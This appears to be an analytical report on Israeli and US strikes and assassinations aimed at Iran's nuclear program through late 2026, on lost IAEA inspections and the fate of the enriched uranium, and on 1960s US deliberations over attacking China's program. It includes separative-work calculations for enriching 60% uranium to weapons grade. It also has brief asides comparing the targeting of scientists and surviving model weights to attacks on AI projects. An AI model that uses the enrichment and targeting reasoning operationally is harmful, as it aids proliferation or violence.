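| February–April 2026 | Eight scientists, by Israel's count | Israel, by its own account |

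Some accounts go further than this evidence supports. FDD (2025) states as fact that Israel killed five Iranian nuclear scientists between 2007 and 2012, and seems to reach five by including Hassanpour. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran.

Israel did not hide its role in the June 2025 killings, but counts of the scientists killed still range from eleven to the "dozens" that Israeli officials claimed in Axios' *Israeli officials see "significant" damage to Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025). Eleven is the best-supported count. All the names on the Israeli military's list also appear among the thirteen in Baghishov's *Names of nuclear scientists killed in Israeli attacks on Iran revealed* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day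 War* counts nineteen but finds no link to weapons work for the other eight. One of those eight was an AI specialist who died after a building across from his home exploded, and another was the wife of a scientist on the Israeli list.

The count for 2026 comes from Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who claimed eight more dead on top of twelve in 2025, according to haqqin.az's *Нетаньяху*. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) names three of the dead. Jabal Amelian was chairman of SPND, the defense research organization that Fakhrizadeh had founded, and Ali Fouladvand was in charge of its research. Mohammad Reza Kia had been a doctoral candidate in nuclear engineering until 2017 and had published a few papers.

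### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The main argument for killing scientists is that some of what they know isn't written down. Someone who has spent years testing explosives learns which faults to look for and which readings to distrust, and usually passes on this tacit knowledge by working alongside others. The Institute for Science and International Security argues that in a program as secretive as Iran's, probably only a few people knew how the latest pieces of work fitted together.

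Such losses should do the most damage to a young program, before its founders have trained anyone. Iraq offers some evidence of this, because its secret bomb program took shape only after Saddam released the physicist Jafar from prison in 1981. But Osirak's destruction had also just changed Saddam's plans, so the two effects are hard to separate. The killing of al-Mashad in 1980 did not prevent the program, since Iraq still had Jafar, who was at least as capable.

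The attacks on Iran's nuclear scientists came late. Fakhrizadeh, Ali-Mohammadi, Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani had all helped to plan the country's nuclear industry in the 1990s, and they became leaders of the Amad Plan, the weapons program that Iran scaled back in 2003. Nobody is known to have attacked any of them until 2010, so they had years to write down and teach what they knew. Minutes from 2003, which Israel stole from a Tehran archive in 2018, record Ali-Mohammadi telling colleagues to gather and document all their scientific work. Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, whom Israel killed in 2025, said much the same. Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani also supervised many theses at Iranian universities.

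Enrichment depended even less on these men. The Washington Post reported that Fakhrizadeh's death would have little effect on the current nuclear program. According to Crisis Group, President Hassan Rouhani claimed that Iran was stronger in enrichment than in any previous year. He was arguing at the time that Iran needed no new nuclear law, but the later growth of its uranium stock supports his claim about enrichment.

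The 2025 killings differed from earlier ones because Israel targeted a whole group of scientists at once. L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'* reports that Israeli intelligence services started with about 100 scientists and cut the list to roughly a dozen. Six of the eleven dead were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, which is how an implosion bomb squeezes its core. Four had worked on neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction. FDD, citing Western government sources, describes three as among the few Iranians able to calculate a bomb's yield, and all three taught at the same university. If that is right, Iran lost both the experts and some of the colleagues most able to train their replacements.

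Their average age was 60, however, so Iran would have had to replace many of them soon anyway. A source in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) says that Israel chose older scientists to destroy the program's "brain trust", but also that Iran had spent a decade or more pushing younger people to study nuclear subjects. Israel itself evidently did not think that knowledge lived only in people's heads, because it also destroyed a copy of the nuclear archive in Tehran. (How many people share the equivalent skills in AI would matter just as much to anyone planning to attack an AI project.)

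Tobey objected in 2012 that attackers would struggle to choose the right people even with good intelligence. They have to predict whose skills the program will need next, and those needs change as the program matures. Building a simple bomb is now more engineering than science, so a technician who can run the machinery may matter more to the program than a famous professor. Israel's targets in 2026 support his point. A security source told Salem and Shalev that the targets included "the ranks that could replace" the dead. Israel would have had little need to target these people if killing the leaders had been enough.

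Claims about the resulting delay come mostly from people with a stake in them. An Israeli ambassador said that the June 2025 killings set the program back "by quite a number of years", Dawn reported. The head of Iran's atomic agency told Frontline that they had "zero impact", saying the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. He may be right about enrichment, but SPND, not his agency, handled bomb design. According to ynet's *כך גויסה מערכת הביטחון להגן על מצגי השווא הפוליטיים של המלחמה* (2026), Israeli officers also told the public that Iran had no leading nuclear scientists left, when quite a few remained.

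Nicole Grajewski, a scholar of Iran's nuclear program, told Salem and Shalev in April 2026 that Iran could still build a gun-type bomb, perhaps within one to two years. This design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. It takes much more uranium than an implosion bomb and is harder to fit on a missile, but it doesn't need the precisely timed explosives that many of the dead scientists specialized in. The killings have therefore probably delayed a compact missile warhead more than a first crude device. Nobody outside Iran can say by how much, partly because bombs also destroyed the laboratories and testing sites that the scientists' successors would use.

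### Fear and the hunt for informers

Killing a scientist may also frighten the others. During the June 2025 war Israel used social media to warn a much larger group that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informers. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, said in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market* that fear of attack could make successors less willing to take part.

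It is plausible that the killings deterred other scientists from nuclear work, but most of the visible evidence suggests otherwise. Abbasi-Davani survived a bomb in November 2010 and was running Iran's atomic agency the following year. He later said on television that he would work on a nuclear weapon if asked. Israeli experts quoted in Ynetnews' *'Dead men walking'* said after the June 2025 war that a new generation had already taken over the roles of the scientists who were killed. Recruitment may still have suffered more than anyone can see, because people who quietly turn down a job go unrecorded. Refusing could also be dangerous. Siegfried Hecker and Abbas Milani, who argued against the killings, noted in CISAC's *Hecker &amp; Milani* that Iranian scientists had faced prison and intimidation from their own government.

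The killings also hampered the program by increasing the need for security. The surviving scientists went into hiding, which makes it harder to hold meetings, run experiments and train students. Iran had good reason to suspect its own people, too. The Mossad had more than 100 Iranian agents in place for the June 2025 attack, and ProPublica reports that the regime's unpopularity had made recruiting them much easier. A program that has to investigate its own staff must work more slowly, though no public source estimates the lost time.

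Killing scientists may slow a nuclear program but also make its progress harder for the attacker to track. Tobey warned that scientists who know a leak could get them killed will keep secrets better. Governments then get less of the information they need to enforce export controls, negotiate or choose what to bomb.

### Iran's December 2020 law

Two days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament voted 232 to 14 for a bill to revive nuclear work that the 2015 agreement had restricted, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The Guardian Council, which vets Iranian laws, approved it on December 2. According to the text in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, the bill required Iran's atomic agency to make at least 120 kilograms of 20% enriched uranium a year. That contains 24 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further. Tasnim's *Iran's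 Parliament Ratifies Outlines of Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* says the bill also called for 1,000 advanced IR-6 centrifuges by March 2021 and a uranium metal plant at Isfahan within five months. Unless sanctions ended within two months, the government also had to stop applying the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors access at short notice to places beyond declared nuclear sites.

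*Iran Moves to Increase Uranium Enrichment and Bar Nuclear Inspectors* (Fassihi and Sanger, 2020) describes the law as a response to the killing. This is only partly convincing, because the law's stated purpose was to lift sanctions and lawmakers can hardly have worked out such detailed targets in two days. The Washington Institute's *Iran's New Nuclear Law* argues that the law was as much theater as reality, because parliament has little say in foreign policy.

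Rouhani thought the bill would damage diplomacy and refused to sign it, so the speaker of parliament had it published without him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Parliament head declares passage of nuclear law in Iran* (2020). Esfandiari's *Iran's Government Delays Implementation Of Law* (2020) reported that the government stalled for the rest of December and that the head of the atomic agency asked where the money was. But by January 12, 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 20% again. The killing helped the policy's supporters defeat a president who opposed it, though it probably didn't create the policy.

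Inspections also suffered. In February 2021 Iran agreed to keep the footage from cameras at its declared sites for three months, but The Iran Primer records that this arrangement lapsed for good on June 24. By then Iran had raised its uranium enrichment from 20% to 60%. If Fakhrizadeh's death brought these steps forward by even a few months, it probably shortened Iran's path to a bomb on balance. By the American assessment, Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003, so there was little for his death to interrupt.

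Tobey had foreseen the trouble with inspectors. The IAEA needs to know who does what in a nuclear program, and a government whose scientists are being killed can argue that giving out names puts lives at risk. In September 2011 Abbasi-Davani demanded that the agency "clear its name" of helping the killers. That December the Associated Press reported that Iran would not let the agency question Asghar Hashemitabar, an explosives expert whom Israel killed in 2025. After the June 2025 attacks, Iran suspended all cooperation with the IAEA. The bill suspending it demanded respect for the security of Iran's "nuclear sites and scientists", according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW 2025). Iran would probably have suspended cooperation over the bombing of its sites even if no scientists had been killed.

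### Can such killings be justified?

Tobey points out that a nuclear scientist, unlike a terrorist, poses no immediate threat of violence, presumably obeys the laws of his own country, and is not obviously a legitimate target unless that country is at war. Steven David, a political scientist quoted in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), replies that German and Japanese leaders in the Second World War would not have hesitated to kill the scientists of the Manhattan Project. That is no doubt true, but it is better evidence of how governments behave in a total war than of what is right or lawful outside one.

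A better defense is that a few deaths may be preferable to a nuclear attack, or to the war a government might otherwise start to prevent one. Tobey accepts that a state expecting annihilation will probably reason this way, though he means this as a prediction, not a justification. He also thinks a deniable killing may carry less risk of retaliation than an air strike. But the argument requires good evidence of a weapons program, a real threat from it, and no diplomatic alternative. The killing must also delay the program, and there is little reason to believe that it did in most of the cases before 2025.

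In June 2025, Israel attacked scientists openly and with much less precision than in its earlier attacks. The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat confirmed 71 civilian deaths in five of the strikes. One strike killed the 17-year-old son of its target, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who was out. Eleven days later, another strike killed Saber and fifteen of the relatives who had gathered to mourn the boy. An Israeli commander told Frontline that Israel had done everything possible to limit harm to others.

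## What have the strikes on Iran since June 2025 destroyed, and what survived?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States wrecked every Iranian enrichment plant known to be working, but the uranium those plants had enriched probably survived. By American intelligence estimates, the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the much longer war that began in February 2026 did not lengthen it further. Iran has not visibly rebuilt any of the bombed sites. It has also kept inspectors out of them, so nobody outside the country can say what has become of the uranium.

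### Twelve days in June, then a longer war

Israel attacked on June 13, 2025, and quickly destroyed the smaller, above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and cut the power to the larger one underground. It had no bombs heavy enough for the third enrichment plant, Fordow, which is inside a mountain. On June 22, American bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bunker busters on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan, where Iran turned uranium into gas for the centrifuges and into metal. The fighting ended two days later. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

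The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after nuclear talks in Geneva. Iran's nuclear program was not the main target, though President Trump has given it as a reason for the war. Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran* quotes the military objectives that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed on April 8: Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its arms industry. The administration did not consistently mention preventing an Iranian bomb as a goal.

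Accounts differ on how hard the second war hit the nuclear sites. An AFP report in Arab News mentions hits on nuclear facilities, while The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* reports no major strikes on them since the 2025 campaign. Both are probably right if the 2026 strikes were small or hit sites already in ruins.

### From "obliterated" to a delay of months

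The table shows how officials and experts have described the results. The first entry is the title of a White House press release, *Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025). The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate leaked at about the same time. The two later intelligence estimates come from a May 2026 Reuters report, relayed by the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. The last two entries come from Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) and Sputnik's *Trump Again Does Not Rule Out US Strikes on Pickaxe Mountain* (2026).

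| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | White House | Facilities "obliterated" |
| June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency (preliminary) | Program delayed by a few months |
| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | Program delayed by one to two years |
| After the June 2025 strikes | US intelligence | 9 to 12 months to a bomb, up from 3 to 6 before |
| May 2026 | US intelligence | Still 9 to 12 months |
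| August 2026 | Ellie Geranmayeh, European Council on Foreign Relations | "The capability is largely still there" |
| November 2026 | President Trump | "We bombed out all of their potential nuclear power" |

These assessments contradict each other less than they seem to. The White House was describing damage to buildings and machines. The damage to the three enrichment plants was real, though "obliterated" exaggerated it. The intelligence agencies were estimating how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium and build a weapon once it decided to. Based on the midpoints of their ranges, the strikes lengthened that time from about four and a half months to ten and a half.

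The 2026 war left the estimate unchanged partly because the attackers had aimed at other targets. Reuters' sources concluded that setting the program back much further might require destroying or removing the highly enriched uranium. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that as far as anyone knows Iran still has all of it, probably too deep underground for American weapons to reach. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and some other officials argue that the war did reduce the nuclear threat, because it wrecked the air defenses that would protect a rebuilt program. That damage makes another strike easier, but it helps little if bombs can't reach the uranium.

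The estimated 9 to 12 months would begin only when Iran started work on a bomb. If it had started as soon as the bombing stopped, and the agencies were right, it could have had one by the summer of 2026. Nobody has reported one, so either Iran did not start or the work is harder than the agencies thought. The estimate may also have stayed the same for a year partly because, with no inspectors at the sites, the agencies had little new information.

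### Why 440.9 kilograms of uranium matters so much

How far its stock of 60% uranium had brought Iran toward a bomb is easiest to see in separative work, the standard measure of the effort that enrichment takes. For any run of the centrifuges, the work in separative work units is

$$S = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $P$, $W$ and $F$ are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The function $V$ is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so $S$ measures how much sorting the centrifuges have done.

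Suppose that Iran feeds in its 60% uranium and accepts waste at 20%. Conservation of mass then fixes the quantities. One kilogram of 90% uranium takes

$$F = \frac{0.9 - 0.2}{0.6 - 0.2} = 1.75 \text{ kg}$$

of feed and leaves 0.75 kilograms of waste. The work still to do is

$$S = 1.758 + 0.75 \times 0.832 - 1.75 \times 0.081 \approx 2.24.$$

Producing the feed took far more. With natural uranium at 0.711% and waste at 0.3%, the same formula gives about 125 units for each kilogram of 60% uranium, or roughly 219 for the 1.75 kilograms. So Iran had already done 99% of the work. (The waste in this example is itself highly enriched, and Iran could feed it back in later.)

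Producing enough material for one bomb, using the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms, would take about 44 kilograms of the stock, so the whole stock is enough for ten bombs. The next table compares the work needed to produce one bomb's worth from the stock with the work needed from scratch. The times are for a single cascade of 164 machines, the size Iran used at Natanz in 2009, and assume a rough yearly output of 0.8 units for an IR-1 and 5 for an IR-6.

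| Starting material | Separative work for 25 kg at 90% | With 164 IR-1s | With 164 IR-6s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | about 4,800 units | 37 years | 6 years |
| 60% uranium | about 56 units | 5 months | 25 days |

A government with only natural uranium needs thousands of centrifuges, and a plant of that size is hard to hide. A government with 60% uranium needs one cascade. This is why the destruction of the big plants bought so little time by the American estimate. Most of the 9 to 12 months presumably goes into setting up a working cascade, turning the gas into metal now that the metallurgy plant at Isfahan is gone, and building the weapon. (A trained AI model would raise a similar problem, because a copy of its weights can survive the data center that produced them.)

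### Where the uranium may be

EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Ynet, the Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 265 to 287 kilograms of this uranium may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. The institute's figure for Isfahan exceeds the IAEA's 200 kilograms by enough uranium for one or two bombs.

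Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so a small crew that got into the tunnels could move it without heavy equipment. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. Shortly before the 2026 war, the IAEA saw "regular vehicular activity" around a tunnel entrance there in commercial satellite images, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Such images can't show what a vehicle is carrying.

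In the spring of 2026, the United States considered sending in ground troops to seize the uranium. By October, Trump had dropped the idea, at least in public. Reuters' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* quotes him saying the uranium is "buried under millions of tons of mountain". If that is accurate, Iran would have trouble using it soon. But Iran can dig for it, and the United States is relying on satellites to detect any digging.

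### What inspectors can no longer check

Under the IAEA's guidelines, inspectors should verify uranium this highly enriched every month, but they last did so before the June 2025 war. The agency told its members in June 2026 that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" and did not know whether Iran was still enriching, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). In November it added that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

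Between June 2025 and February 2026, Iran let IAEA inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction. Since the second war began, they have seen only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. So the second war, which gained no time by the American estimate, also seems to have ended most of the agency's remaining access. But relations were already poor. On February 2, 2026, Iran had written to the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under threat of attack.

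Iran also now demands more before it will readmit inspectors. In 2025 it signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo about practical concerns such as contamination at the bombed sites. Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in November 2026 that Iran now wants a broader political settlement first, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would have to wait for a permanent end to the war, and suggested that they probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic agency, insists that the IAEA condemn the attacks before it asks for anything. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) dismisses all such reasons as pretexts. It is right that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections depend on a political statement.

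Still, Gharibabadi's suspicion has some basis, because a report on which tunnels survived would help anyone planning another raid. Washington plainly lacks that information. Trump says he obliterated the program, but in November Washington offered up to $20 million for information about it, according to Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026). An attack gives the target a reason to hide what is left, so the attacker then knows less about the program than before.

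In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in twenty years. The board had already found Iran in breach in June 2025, shortly before the first strikes. The referral will probably achieve little because Russia and China can veto any action by the Council. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that in November both countries joined Iran in arguing that full inspections must wait until the attacks and threats stop.

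Even with full access, inspectors might not be able to establish where all the uranium went. Suppose they dug out 400 of the 441 kilograms. The other 41, almost enough for a bomb, could have leaked from broken cylinders or still be under uncleared rubble, or Iran could have hidden them. Without an unbroken record of the uranium, the inspectors couldn't tell which explanation was true.

### An unseen plant and an unbombed mountain

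Iran may also have enrichment equipment that the strikes missed. On June 12, 2025, it told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. The agency planned to inspect the plant the next day, but Israel attacked that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network that the attackers bombed in June 2025.

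If they are right, Iran may have an enrichment hall in the same tunnels as most of its 60% uranium. Nobody has shown that the hall contains working centrifuges. It may be empty, or the bombs may have damaged it. But a single cascade of modern centrifuges would be enough to enrich a bomb's worth of that uranium to weapons grade in weeks, so the inspection that Israel's attack prevented would have been unusually valuable.

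Iran chose Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers south of Natanz, as the site to replace the assembly building wrecked in July 2020. The tunnels there are at least 100 meters deep, according to Reuters, as cited by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Vujanovic (2026) warns in *What is Pickaxe Mountain?* that American bunker busters may not be able to reach them. Neither campaign hit the site, as Cook (2026) notes in *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*.

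Israeli intelligence reportedly told Washington that Iran might have moved centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. According to Outlook India's *Trump’s Pickaxe Mountain Threat*, the think tank CSIS analyzed satellite images in September 2026 and found more construction, including reinforced tunnel entrances, but could neither confirm nor rule out the transfer. The images also suggested that the site might not be ready for enrichment yet. Trump spoke of a "little activity" in September, but said in late November that Washington had seen no real activity, Sky News Arabia reported.

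### Has Iran decided to build a bomb?

The attacks have plausibly hardened Iran's intentions, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for a weapon may grow stronger the longer the war goes on. Iran had stayed just short of a bomb for years, but its enemies still attacked it twice in nine months. The second attack killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, who had long said in public that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. Some Iranians now call for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Grossi said would not be "a wise decision".

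Iran's leaders have also refused to give up the uranium. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a "red line" in November, and CBS News' *Iran War Updates* reported a vow not to part with a "single particle". These refusals are limited evidence that Iran intends to build a bomb. Iran was already resisting the same demand in February, before the second war. The stock is also one of the few things it can trade for an end to sanctions and the return of its frozen assets, and a government that planned to trade it eventually would still refuse until it had a deal.

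The lack of visible rebuilding is some evidence that Iran is not restoring its program, but it is limited. A government that expected another raid would be unlikely to rebuild at Fordow, in full view of satellites, when a small hidden hall would be enough. Iraq's secret program also went undetected after the Osirak raid.

Pickaxe Mountain is better evidence, because Iran has kept building there despite the threats. Iran began work in 2020 and has had a pressing need for the site since June 2025, yet analysts still judge it unfinished. Iran seems to be preserving its option to build a bomb rather than rushing to build one. Fear of another strike would explain this, and so would the absence of any decision to build a bomb. The killing of so many senior weapon specialists may also have slowed any work on a design. Outsiders can't tell these causes apart, but the difference matters because restraint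 based on fear will last only as long as the threat is believable.

### Bombing again whenever Iran rebuilds

Israel and the United States now have, in effect, a standing policy of striking again if Iran rebuilds. An attacker that can keep striking does not need any single raid to cause a long delay. If each raid sets Iran back a year and takes a week to repeat, Iran may never finish rebuilding. The policy has had some success so far, since Iran's known enrichment capacity is still close to zero.

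Further strikes depend on seeing what Iran rebuilds. Before June 2025, inspectors counted Iran's centrifuges and weighed its uranium, and their reports were in effect the best available list of targets. Now the attackers rely on satellites, spies and a reward for information. They would probably still detect a large new plant, but they might miss a single cascade of centrifuges in an existing tunnel.

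Each round of strikes also makes the next one harder, because bombs destroy what is exposed and Iran then moves what remains deeper underground and builds new facilities there. Iraq similarly spread out its program after 1981. Trump claims the United States could deal with Pickaxe Mountain "in an hour", and The Jerusalem Post's *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again* reports that he has publicly named it as the next target. The warning gives Iran a good reason to move anything valuable out, so even a successful strike might destroy little more than tunnels.

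The attackers must also be willing to accept Iran's retaliation each time they strike. Iran did little lasting harm in June 2025, but in 2026 it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. A British naval monitoring center counted at least 17 attacks on ships in the area in November, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran's military chief has since threatened to hit the region's oil terminals if anyone attacks Iranian energy plants. The risk of retaliation makes new strikes on Iran less certain than the threats suggest. The Associated Press reported that Netanyahu came a "step away" from ordering new attacks in late 2026 and held off because he could not get American support, although his office called the story false.

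For now Washington prefers economic pressure to military action. Rubio said on December 2 that he saw no need for military action "at this stage", given the damage done by sanctions and a naval blockade, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'* reports that Trump will wait until the new year to decide on further action. By then the Democrats, who have tried to restrict war funding, will control both houses of Congress.

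## Why did the United States not attack China's nuclear program?

On September 15, 1964, a month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided to let the test go ahead. Under John F. Kennedy, American officials had studied air strikes and commando raids against China's nuclear plants and asked the Soviet Union to help. But the Soviets refused, and Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China, especially just before an election. A State Department study had also concluded that a Chinese bomb would change too little to justify the risks of an attack.

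### Kennedy's alarm

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the fullest account, based on declassified documents. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up the effort. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing that an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants, since there were only a couple of them.

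Kennedy's officials worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about the political effects of a Chinese bomb. They feared that China's neighbors would loosen their ties with Washington and that India or Japan might build bombs of their own. One official proposed helping India to test a bomb before China did. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused, saying that this would lead "down a jungle path from which I see no exit". Officials began looking for ways to stop China from getting the bomb before anyone in the government had written a full analysis of what it would change, and nobody wrote one in Kennedy's first two years.

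### Bombers, commandos and an "accidental drop"

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of ways to coerce China. The options included sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. The acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, was a hawk, but in his cover note he called the open use of force "unrealistic". He argued that even if force made China sign a test ban, nothing would make China comply with it. He also thought that Soviet cooperation could decide whether China gave in quickly or the fighting spread.

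That July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff for a plan to bomb China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished one in December, but it required so many flights that they suggested considering a nuclear attack instead. Civilian officials seem to have ignored that suggestion.

In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed that the United States fly Nationalist commandos to the plants. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as remote as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier, but the CIA agreed to study the idea with Taiwan. That fall a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly a spy plane with a heat-sensing camera over Baotou to find out whether the suspected reactor there was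 running. A running reactor was off limits to attack, a problem Israel later faced at Osirak and al-Kibar.

### Asking Moscow

The Soviet Union seemed to be the best hope for stopping China's program, since it was quarreling bitterly with China and had cut off its nuclear aid. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a June 1963 White House meeting at which Foster said that, with Soviet help, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Officials removed these words when they first published the record. A Pentagon paper from the same month included options as extreme as joint American and Soviet air strikes.

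Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, to Moscow in July to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. He also told Harriman to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would take action against China's program or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. His administration was studying a military option, but Kennedy may not have had anything specific in mind.

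Khrushchev was not interested. He played down the quarrel with China and said that a bomb would make the Chinese "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He may have believed this, but he also had little choice. His talks with a Chinese delegation had just broken down, and news that he was discussing an attack on another communist state with the Americans would have badly damaged his standing in the communist world.

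### Robert Johnson's argument

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, took up the question Kennedy's advisers had skipped. He finished a long study of what a Chinese bomb would change in 1963 and another on attacking the program in April 1964. (He is "Robert Johnson" here throughout, to distinguish him from the president.)

He began by arguing that American bombers and missiles could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States. Using a bomb first would therefore be close to suicidal for China, except perhaps under a serious attack on its territory. He expected China to want a bomb mainly to deter such an attack. It might also hope to frighten its neighbors, but the United States could counter that by reassuring them and keeping enough conventional forces in the region. Even missiles that could reach America would not help China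 much, since it would still lose far more in any exchange. China would have to become a great industrial power before it could become a first-rank nuclear one, and it would then have even more to lose.

Robert Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, estimated that an attack would at best put China's nuclear plants out of operation for "perhaps four to five" years. China was determined to have a bomb and would probably rebuild underground, behind stronger air defenses. The United States would then have to decide whether to attack again under worse conditions. A lasting effect would require destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists as well, and aerial photographs could not show where either was. The estimate also depended on the United States knowing about every important plant, which it did not.

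None of the available methods looked good.

| Method | Robert Johnson's main objection |
|---|---|
| American air strikes | Complete destruction would take a large attack, hard to justify unless China had attacked someone |
| Air strikes by Taiwan | Taiwan had no real bomber force, so American help would be obvious |
| Saboteurs already in China | The United States had none |
| About 100 commandos dropped by air | They could break key equipment but not destroy a plant, and would probably all die |

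Commandos were the least bad choice because Washington could try to deny involvement. But if they struck only one plant, China would guard the others, so they would have to strike all of them at once. China might also hide the damage, or make superficial repairs so that photographs could not show whether a reactor still worked.

Last, he considered how an attack could hurt the United States. China might retaliate against Taiwan, forcing the United States to choose between a wider war and abandoning an ally. Much of the world would see the attack as an unprovoked act by a white power trying to keep Asians weak. Washington was also telling Asian governments that a Chinese bomb would hardly matter, which would be hard to reconcile with bombing China to prevent one. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons might have provided a legal case, but he doubted that anyone could negotiate them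 in time or that other countries would accept them as grounds for a unilateral attack. He concluded that the United States should consider striking the plants only in response to major Chinese aggression.

Robert Johnson's argument depends mostly on his claim that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb. If it could not, delaying the bomb by four or five years might have been worth a good deal of risk. His critics therefore mostly attacked his view of the threat. Bundy and a colleague thought a related State Department paper "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, an official at the arms control agency, argued that losing just two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought Johnson gave too little weight to the chance of discouraging other countries from building bombs. In October 1964 a Pentagon office predicted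 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could mean 100 million American deaths. But RAND and the State Department's intelligence analysts, like Johnson, had expected China to be cautious, and by then most of the government agreed.

### What American intelligence got wrong

American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, as the first tests by the other nuclear powers had. A bomb needs less plutonium than uranium, and the analysts knew that enriching uranium was laborious. This assumption influenced how they interpreted the photographs.

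| Subject | What analysts believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The first bomb | Plutonium | Highly enriched uranium |
| Baotou | A small plutonium reactor | A plant that made reactor fuel parts and processed uranium for enrichment |
| The Lanzhou enrichment plant | Too small and far from finished | Made its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 |
| Date of the first test, as estimated in August 1964 | Probably after the end of 1964 | October 16, 1964 |

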